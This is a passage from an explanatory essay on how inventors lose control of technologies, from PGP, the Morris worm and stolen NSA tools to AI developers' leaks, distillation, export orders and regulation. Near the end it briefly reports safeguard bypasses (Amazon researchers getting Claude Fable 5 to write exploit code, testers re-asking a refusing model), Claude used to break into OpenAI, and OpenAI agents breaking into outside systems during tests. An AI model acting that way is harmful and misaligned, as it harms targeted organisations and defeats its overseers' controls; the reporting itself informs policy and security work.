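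The government tried to control encryption through criminal law. Customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask about the "export" of PGP, according to Reason's *Code Blues*. He maintained that he had not put the program online himself, and prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996, as IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported. By then people abroad had been using PGP for more than four years, and a conviction would not have removed their copies. Zimmermann thinks the investigation made PGP more popular.

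In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would give telephones strong encryption, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called *key escrow*. Officials presented it as voluntary. EPIC, a privacy group that obtained internal government documents, reports in *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* that the FBI believed this type of encryption would have to be mandatory. The FBI had a point, because criminals had little reason to choose a system they knew the government could read. The computer scientist Matt Blaze makes the same objection in his retrospective, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*.

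Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper system in 1994. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, call this the chip's "final death blow". But the administration kept proposing other forms of key escrow for several years, so the flaw can't explain why it finally gave up on escrow. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was industry's warning that escrow would hurt American technology companies abroad. That explanation fits the timing better.

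The export controls drew the same warning. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, and experts projected that American companies would lose billions of dollars. The government relaxed the controls in stages from 1996. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to private customers in all but a few embargoed countries, usually after a technical review. It also allowed foreign employees of American computer companies to work on encryption inside the United States without an export licence.

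### Did the feared harm follow?

The NSA and its allies lost exclusive possession of strong encryption and much of their authority over who used it. Zimmermann gave up control of PGP by choice and had wanted it to spread worldwide. Vermeer thinks the export controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but not among the determined users who probably worried the agencies most.

Some criminals and spies did become harder to overhear, and police forces still complain about phones they can't open. The size of the problem is uncertain. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had overcounted the phones it was locked out of. It had claimed nearly 7,800 in a year, but press reports put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000. Intelligence agencies lost their monopoly but kept much of their ability to listen. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had found ways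 around a good deal of encryption, partly by trying to weaken widely used standards.

But online banking and shopping depend on strong encryption. Zimmermann also credits PGP with helping to get 8,000 civilians out of danger during the Kosovo conflict, though he is not a neutral source. The export controls also did some harm. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted weak encryption designed to comply with the 1990s export rules, which left their visitors open to eavesdropping.

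Criminals now use public-key methods in *ransomware*, programs that encrypt a victim's files so that the criminals can demand money for the key. This serious harm played little part in the debate.

### The Morris worm

In 2004 a retired NSA scientist, Robert Morris, told Zimmermann that the agency had worried particularly about PGP's published source code, because it would teach many people to write strong encryption themselves. Morris's son, Robert Tappan Morris, had lost control of a program of his own in 1988. As a first-year graduate student at Cornell, he wrote a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without help. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, he wanted to show how inadequate network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice.

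The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy before installing another. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them always return a yes, so he designed the worm to install itself anyway after one in seven yes responses. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. A machine checked 700 times in a night would end up with about 100 extra copies and slow to a halt.

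In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who were part of an MIT team that analyzed the worm, blame different mistakes. They found that copies arriving within seconds of each other often failed to detect one another. Even a copy that was due to quit kept attacking other machines for a while first. Both explanations may be right, and both place the fault in the code meant to limit the number of copies. Eichin and Rochlis add that the overcrowding led to the worm's discovery. A more competent version might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

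Morris released the worm on the evening of 2 November and soon saw that it was spreading much faster than he had expected. He had no way to stop it. He contacted a friend at Harvard, and at 3:34 the next morning the friend anonymously posted instructions for blocking it. But many sites had shut off their mail to keep the worm out, so they couldn't receive advice on how to fix the problem. The friend's message took more than a day to reach MIT.

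Programmers at Berkeley posted a first repair before six on Thursday morning, and most sites had got rid of the worm by Friday evening. University researchers did most of this work. The teams at MIT and Berkeley kept their reconstruction of the worm's code private because they feared somebody would release a more destructive version before everyone had installed the repairs. Their caution was sensible, since several vendors reportedly still had not supplied repairs more than a month later, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

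The usual estimate that the worm infected 6,000 computers is poorly supported. GAO traced it to an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines were infected, which someone applied to the whole internet of about 60,000 computers. Other sites may have had fewer vulnerable machines than MIT. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000.

The damage estimates are less reliable. John McAfee, who sold antivirus software, put the damage at $96 million on behalf of an industry association, which Cornell's inquiry called "grossly exaggerated and self-serving". Virus Bulletin reported that most knowledgeable observers accepted $200,000. That looks too low, because two government laboratories alone put their combined losses at $172,500. The Harvard researcher's range of $100,000 to $10 million at least reflects how little anyone knew.

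The worm destroyed no files, and Morris received probation, community service and a fine of $10,050. He had lost operational control. A command to stop the worm immediately would have prevented most of the harm, but he had not built one and had deliberately made the worm hard for anyone else to stop.

### The stolen NSA tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacking tools from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who its members were or when they got the tools. The newest files in their first release dated from 2013, so the theft may have happened about three years before the public heard of it. The security company Symantec later found that hackers linked to China had been using versions of some of the tools since March 2016, perhaps after noticing them in attacks on Chinese targets.

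On 14 April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published a set that included a tool for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May someone used the tool to spread a ransomware worm called WannaCry. Europol, the European police agency, estimated that it hit 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England, and the National Health Service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread the same day by accidentally triggering an off switch in the worm. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

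NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware, but victims couldn't realistically get their data back by paying. It began in Ukraine, and the American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, so the attackers apparently couldn't confine it either.

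The stolen tools did not cause all of this damage. NotPetya also spread by other means, so it reached some machines that already had Microsoft's patch. The $10 billion figure is a rough estimate from officials who wanted to stress how reckless Russia had been.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the episode to a theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. Unlike a missile, however, software can be stolen without its owner noticing and used many times. Smith mainly objected that the NSA had kept the flaw in Windows secret. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used the tool for more than five years to gather valuable intelligence. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw at the start, it would have given up that intelligence, but most computers would probably have been patched long before anyone published the tool.

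### Firms that kept their software to themselves

Plenty of firms have nevertheless kept valuable software exclusive for decades. In 1989 GAO described Berkeley as unusual because it gave its users *source code*, the version of a program that programmers write and read. Most vendors supplied only the translated version that computers run, which customers can copy but cannot easily alter. Microsoft has sold Windows this way since 1985. Parts of its source code leaked in 2004 and 2020, but no major competitor built a product on them. A competitor that did would have risked a lawsuit, and its copy would have gone out of date as Microsoft changed the original.

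A *hosted service* offers better protection, because customers never receive the program. Google has run its search engine on its own computers since 1998 and sends users only the results. A thief who copied the code would lack Google's index of the web and the data centres needed to run the search engine. Even so, Google disclosed in 2010 that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property.

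Companies can also protect a *signing key*, a secret number that they use to mark software as genuine. Apple uses such keys to control which programs an ordinary iPhone will run, and nobody is publicly known to have stolen the most important ones. Apple needs very few copies, and a company can keep a key inside sealed hardware that signs files without revealing it. DVD player makers, by contrast, had to put secret keys into every player they sold, and programmers extracted one in 1999, about three years after the first players went on sale.

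A company that keeps a key in-house can still lose it. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, and Microsoft never established how they had got it. Other firms may have lost secrets without noticing or without disclosing it, so the list of successes probably overstates how often firms kept control.

Even perfect security would not have stopped competitors from writing their own programs. AT&T restricted access to the source code of Unix, an operating system its researchers had developed. In 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, began writing a free system that worked much the same way without using AT&T's code. His system, Linux, now runs most of the world's web servers.

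## What causes innovators to lose control?

Six causes account for most of the losses of control in the nuclear, biological, financial and software cases. AT&T lost control of Unix because others could write a similar system. Knight Capital lost control of its trading because its engineers did not know what their own servers were doing. A precaution against one of these losses would not have helped with the other. A further cause is conflict between a principal, who delegates a task, and the agent who carries it out, but this matters most when the technology itself is the agent.

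### Knowledge spreads

Innovators can lose control when employees change jobs, spies copy documents, or customers take products apart. Outsiders may also have the same idea independently, as Diffie and Hellman did while GCHQ was keeping public-key cryptography secret. Contracts and security checks help against disloyal staff, and a hosted service lets customers use a product without having a copy to take apart. A patent is the only real defence against independent invention, but it normally requires the inventor to publish the idea.

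The economist David Teece (1986) asked why innovators often earn little from their inventions while imitators and suppliers do well. Part of his answer is that it depends on the nature of the technology and how well the law protects it. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, a related chapter, calls these the main parts of the *appropriability regime*. Coca-Cola can protect its syrup recipe because drinking the product doesn't reveal it. The simplex algorithm, a method for making the best use of limited resources, is hard to protect because anyone who reads about it can use it.

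When imitation is easy, an innovator's success depends largely on *complementary assets* such as factories, distribution and repair services. An innovator can hire a general-purpose factory on ordinary terms, but the owner of a specialised plant can demand most of the profit or make a rival version. While several designs are still competing, an innovator does best by building prototypes cheaply and staying close to its customers. Once the market settles on a *dominant design*, the advantage passes to whoever can produce it at the lowest cost. The British company EMI brought the CT scanner to the United States in 1973, but it lacked the training and service network that hospitals needed. It lost the lead within six years and soon left the business.

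Teece was writing about profit rather than control, but an innovator without the right assets can lose both, because the company that supplies most hospitals also decides which scanners they can buy. By the same argument, an innovator that owns the scarce asset has an advantage, as the United States did with its uranium enrichment plants.

### A stronger party takes over

Innovators depend on other people for money, customers and permission to operate. A party that controls any of these can take over the technology, sometimes without seizing anything.

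Guglielmo Marconi's British company pioneered commercial radio, and its subsidiary, American Marconi, came to dominate the business in the United States. The US Navy had been on bad terms with the subsidiary since 1899, when the subsidiary offered to lease equipment to the Navy but refused to sell it. The government took control of the country's radio stations during the First World War, and afterwards naval officers did not want to return them to a British-controlled company.

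British Marconi was also trying to get exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, a General Electric machine that could send radio signals reliably across an ocean. *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) reports that Marconi offered about $3 million for 24 transmitters, then another $1 million towards development costs. Stanford Hooper, a naval officer, warned Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels that the sale would strengthen Britain's position in world communications. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary, asked General Electric to consult the Navy before agreeing to anything.

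On 7 and 8 April 1919, Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard met General Electric's directors in New York. Bullard told one of them, Owen Young, that President Woodrow Wilson wanted an American-controlled radio company. The directors replied that they had to recover the more than a million dollars they had spent on the machine, and that no American radio company could afford to buy it. But after more appeals to their patriotism, they voted to end the talks with Marconi. According to an account in the magazine Radio Broadcast, Young was convinced that going ahead with the deal would be unpatriotic.

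General Electric now had an expensive machine and no customer, so it planned a radio company of its own. Naval officers helped draft an agreement under which the Navy would urge Congress to grant the company a monopoly. Daniels still wanted the government to own radio and hesitated to sign because of the monopoly, and General Electric went ahead without him.

Hooper had meanwhile told Edward Nally, who ran American Marconi, that British control had to end but that the staff could move to the new company. Nally sailed to England with a General Electric lawyer to buy out the British shareholders. British Marconi's directors believed Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations, and on 5 September they reluctantly sold 364,826 shares. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on 17 October and took over American Marconi's business a month later. The College of New Jersey's *RCA*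 notes that this business included hundreds of installations on ships. The new company's rules required its directors to be American and limited foreigners to 20% of the voting shares. Nally became its president.

British Marconi's sale falls between a transfer and a loss, since the company agreed to the deal but would not have chosen it. General Electric also lost some authority, because it had invented the alternator but could no longer sell it to the customer it wanted. The extent of Wilson's role is uncertain. Nobody looked into it until 1929, after he and Bullard had died, and Howeth, himself a retired naval captain, infers much of it from circumstantial evidence.

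The Navy didn't keep much authority either. Within 30 months, Young said he knew of no government department that could speak authoritatively about radio. General Electric had to give up its stake in RCA in 1932 to settle an antitrust case.

A takeover like this can happen only when the stronger party thinks it can't leave the technology in other hands and has power over the innovator's property or customers. It is easier if the staff are willing to stay, as most of the Manhattan Project's scientists did under General Groves. The law can prevent a takeover. Daniels never persuaded Congress to nationalise radio, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

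### Competitors profit from caution

An innovator can have every legal right over a technology and still feel unable to hold back from using it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, developed this idea in a 2015 article on *technological determinism*, the view that technology shapes society and develops in ways people do little to choose. Most historians of technology reject strong versions of this view because they find people making real choices when they study an invention closely. Dafoe argued that both sides can be right at different scales. An engineer or a town may have plenty of choice, but over generations military and economic competition limits what whole societies can do. Societies that reject a useful technology risk being conquered or outgrown by those that adopt it, and many adopt it for that reason.

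Selection through growth alone can be slow. If a careful company grows by 10% a year and a careless rival of the same size grows by 15%, the rival will be about 2.4 times as large after 20 years. That gives the careful company a long time to change its policy. But fear of falling behind can change a policy in a week, even if the fear is mistaken, as Szilard's fear of a German bomb turned out to be.

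Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, found in two centuries of data that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states. They attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. The finding supports Dafoe's mechanism, although adopting railways or telephones quickly isn't the same as abandoning precautions.

Competition weakens restraint most when caution puts innovators at a serious disadvantage and nobody can check whether rivals are being cautious too. J.P. Morgan largely stayed out of mortgage derivatives, which left more of the business to other banks. A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage if somebody enforces it. Isolation can have the same effect. Japan's Tokugawa rulers tightly restricted firearms for more than two centuries while they faced little threat from abroad, but Japan rearmed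 quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. In some markets, caution attracts customers, since few people want to fly with an airline known for crashes.

### Any one of many can act

A harmful technology may be released through the unilateralist's curse even when nobody is competing and everybody means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the curse with a simple model. Each actor estimates the value of releasing the technology, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. The true value is negative, but an actor who overestimates it by enough will think it is positive and release the technology.

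If each of *n* actors has a chance *p* of making this mistake, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases the technology is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 50 actors each have an independent 2% chance of going ahead by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. To get that below 10%, each actor's chance of error would have to fall to about 0.2%. When the actors' errors in judging the harm are typically as large as the harm itself, each has a 16% chance of going ahead, and with only four actors the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

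The result depends on the actors making mistakes independently. If all 50 rely on the same report and would make the same mistake, the chance stays close to 2%. The actors must also be able to act alone, as Joliot-Curie's laboratory could in 1939. When everybody has a veto instead, the bias reverses, because the most pessimistic member can block a good idea.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse depends on actors who are not fully rational. Someone who discovers a dangerous technique and sees that no one else has published it should wonder whether the others know of a reason not to. Bostrom and colleagues accept this point. In one version of their model, an actor in a group of four should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in estimating it. But they doubt that people can often make such calculations, and an actor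 may not know how many others there are.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't show unilateral action to be harmful on the whole. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether their advice would have improved matters in the past. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged dissent so strongly that some extra recklessness helped. This disagreement is about whether release is good, but those who wanted to keep a secret lose control of it either way. In 1979, for example, the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which the governments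 that knew how to build one had wanted to keep secret.

A majority vote works well in the model if the losers accept the result, because a few extreme estimates don't affect it. Recombinant DNA researchers reached a similar result by consensus when they paused their experiments until the Asilomar conference. Another approach is to reduce the number of decision-makers, *n*, as Breit's committee did in 1940 by working through a few journal editors.

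### Small failures combine

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident and concluded that no operator could have been expected to understand it in time. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that combine two properties. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect each other in ways that are hard to foresee. The other is *tight coupling*, which means that one step follows another so closely that there is little time or slack to correct a mistake. Perrow contrasts a dam with a university.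 A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can understand how a failure spreads. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can replace an absent dean or reverse a bad decision.

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage. *Book Review*, a discussion of Perrow's work, explains that operators need freedom to improvise because the system is complex, but tight coupling requires central control. Adding backups may not help. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) notes that NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 partly because it trusted a second rubber seal to work if the first failed. Both seals failed, and the shuttle broke apart.

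Berkeley researchers Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity grid, where people did dangerous and complicated work with very few serious failures. *High reliability organizations* (2019) attributes this record to practices such as constant training, learning from near-misses, and letting the people closest to a danger respond to it. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and only seven in 2015. The Navy's fleet also shrank a lot over that period, but not nearly enough to explain the improvement.

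Sagan's study of nuclear near-misses, *The Limits of Safety*, tested the two theories. He chose American nuclear weapons as a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the military had spent heavily on safety and the optimists would have expected few close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of a wiring mistake, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin gave the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

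In another case, a safety measure created a new danger. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs, and in January 1968 it caught fire and crashed near the base. A nuclear explosion there would have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it, and American commanders might have mistaken this for a Soviet attack.

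Leveson and colleagues don't think Sagan's evidence settles the argument, since each near-miss shows both that something went wrong and that something stopped it. They also question how Perrow classified systems. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most dangerous, yet both have had few accidents of the kind his theory predicts. Mining, which he rated lower, has had many. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex or tightly coupled a system was partly from how often it failed.

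They mainly argue that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct errors. Normal accidents are therefore not inevitable across a whole industry, though they may be hard to avoid in a particular design. Knight Capital's system had so little slack that its engineers spread the fault to seven more servers while trying to fix it. Slack costs money and slows systems down, so competition gives firms a reason to remove it.

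### Switching off becomes too costly

People may be technically able to stop a technology but depend on it too much to do so. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

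Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, argued that large technical systems acquire *technological momentum* as they collect machinery, trained workers, investors and organisations with an interest in keeping them going. He thought that society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, but that this reverses as the system matures. One of his examples was IG Farben, a German chemical company that had invested heavily in plant and expertise for making petrol from coal before oil became cheap. In 1933 it made an agreement with the Nazi government, which guaranteed a price for the fuel.

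People have nevertheless withdrawn some deeply entrenched technologies, including leaded petrol, which Collingridge used as an example of entrenchment. American companies began selling it in 1923, and doctors warned about it within two years. The United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Countries withdrew CFCs faster. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and rich countries had largely ended production by 1996.

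The withdrawals of leaded petrol and CFCs both depended on substitutes. Refiners could raise the quality of petrol in other ways, and a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs and expected to sell the replacements. People could therefore keep their cars and refrigerators. A technology with no good substitute would be harder to give up, as American officials found when banks and online shops came to depend on strong encryption. Even with substitutes, withdrawing leaded petrol took a long time, and children breathed the lead throughout. Collingridge advised keeping decisions reversible by preserving alternatives and avoiding designs that are hard to alter.

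### How the causes combine

The six causes affect different kinds of control first, but a loss of one kind can lead to others.

| Cause | Control lost first | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge spreads | Exclusive possession | Authority over how others use copies |
| A stronger party takes over | Authority over use | Exclusive possession |
| Competitors profit from caution | Authority over use, which remains on paper | Operational control, if firms cut testing |
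| Any one of many can act | Exclusive possession | Authority over use and control over effects |
| Small failures combine | Operational control | Control over effects |
| Switching off becomes too costly | Control over effects | Operational control, if nobody dares use the stop command |

The formula for the unilateralist's curse illustrates how the causes can reinforce each other. If five actors each have a 2% chance of releasing a technology, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. If knowledge spreads until 50 actors have the technology, that chance rises to 64%. If competition then makes them less careful, so that each actor's chance of releasing it rises from 2% to 5%, the overall chance reaches 92%.

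Precautions can also conflict. The Manhattan Project's secrecy slowed the spread of knowledge, but it also kept outside scientists from checking whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Concentrating a technology in one well-guarded laboratory reduces the number of people who could release it, but makes the technology easier for a government to take over. A second supplier protects customers from depending on one company, but its employees also know how the technology works.

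## Can AI developers keep their systems from rivals and governments?

Many earlier inventors lost control of their inventions to rivals and governments, and AI developers now face pressure from both. As far as outsiders can tell, the leading closed developers are still the only ones who hold the weights of their best models. But competitors match those models within months, and in June 2026 an American government order took Anthropic's newest model off the market three days after its launch.

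### The gap between open and closed models

The developer of a closed model can refuse customers, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model. Once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone with suitable hardware can get the same capability despite these precautions. The time lag between the best closed models and equally capable open ones therefore roughly measures how long the precautions are useful.

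Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. They used an index that combines many benchmark tests into one score. For each day, they took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They used a lenient rule, counting the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these comparisons. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

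Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But the plausible range for Kimi's score ran from 148 to 159, so it could have been level with either model or with a newer one.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test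 as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Epoch AI warns that its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at about seven months. AISI, by contrast, thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not optimize its setup for them. It also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. British and American government testers later examined Moonshot's Kimi K3.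 According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at attacking software.

A rival can get within a few months of the leading model without stealing it. Moonshot trained its own weights, and Anthropic has lost only part of its lead. It still has exclusive possession of Claude and can correct, monitor or withdraw it. A thief would have the best model at once, but would stay ahead of people who simply waited only until open models caught up, and so would have to keep stealing to remain at the frontier.

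### How rivals catch up

Some of the most important knowledge was never secret. In 2017 Google researchers published the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Reaching a given level of ability also takes less and less computation. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about a sixth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, and V3 scored higher.

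Rivals can also train a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers, a method called *distillation*. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples, trained a small Meta model on them, and got a passable chatbot for less than $600. This kind of imitation copies style more easily than skill, and the small model remained much less capable than OpenAI's.

Companies routinely distil their own models, but leading developers forbid competitors from distilling theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, so distilling Claude can hardly explain most of what DeepSeek achieved. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation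 attacks* (2026) reports that American developers have agreed to work together against the practice and that China rejects the allegations. Blocking suspicious accounts may not be enough, because foreign developers have also bought records of legitimate customers' conversations with the models. Hosting a model protects its weights, but the developer still has to send customers answers, which competitors can use to train their own models.

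Many open models exist because their makers chose to release them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Safeguards on closed models had just blocked Hugging Face's staff from investigating a break-in, so they turned to open models. AISI acknowledges such benefits, but the safeguards on open models barely hindered its tests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers asked again a few times.

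### Leaks and theft

In the best-known leak of an AI model, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had shared privately. Both companies had already given the weights to outsiders, so neither leak is strong evidence of how hard it is to break into a well-guarded company.

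Insiders have taken other secrets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese firms. In October 2026 American authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Vox article, reports that the device stayed there for days. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data.

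Security testers have also found it easy to get into AI developers' systems. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code with Claude's help. Lebanon24 adds that a start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal messaging system in less than 12 hours. A competitor could learn a good deal from such messages about how Anthropic trains its models, even without the weights.

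OpenAI employees warned its leaders about weak internal security for years, according to *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation. Much of the company's code sat in a shared store where staff could read about projects unrelated to their own. OpenAI replied that it keeps its model weights and most sensitive projects in separate systems. One source told Reuters that the company moved about a quarter of its production-systems engineers to security work in August 2026.

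Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is only partly reassuring, because breaches can stay secret for a long time. A hacker read messages on an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023, and the public did not find out until the New York Times reported it more than a year later. The theft of the NSA's hacking tools may have stayed secret for even longer.

### What keeps rivals behind

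The size of a model's weight file makes it harder to steal. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill a terabyte. If a company lets only one megabyte a second leave the system that holds the file, copying it out takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff that long to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way. The limit doesn't protect the ideas behind a model, because they may fit on a few pages.

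A rival that knows how to build an advanced model still needs chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the restrictions were a bigger problem for his company than money. A shortage of chips limits both how large a model a company can train and how many customers it can serve. This shortage is the closest parallel in AI to the shortage of enriched uranium, although chips are much easier to smuggle and better methods can often make up for having fewer of them.

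Developers can also delay access to their strongest models. Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending their own systems. Staged release gives defenders time and reduces the number of people who can copy the model's answers. But the developer loses sales, so a company that fears its competitors has a reason to shorten the delay.

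### What governments can require

Governments can still limit how people use a model that its developer has kept from rivals. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work best against closed models, because nobody can recall published weights.

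American states require less of developers. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. At the national level, the Associated Press reported in September 2026 that six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

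States can also sue AI developers. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Inc. Russia reports that he relies partly on the state's unfair competition law and wants court orders that would change how OpenAI develops and tests its models. OpenAI says it has strengthened its monitoring and that the lawsuit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem. If Bonta wins, a judge will have some authority over work that OpenAI has so far managed as it saw fit.

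### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

The American government has shown that it can act much faster than a court. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the Department of Commerce issued the order under export control powers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

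The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the order gave no specific details of the danger. It argued that recalling a product over a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. But Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

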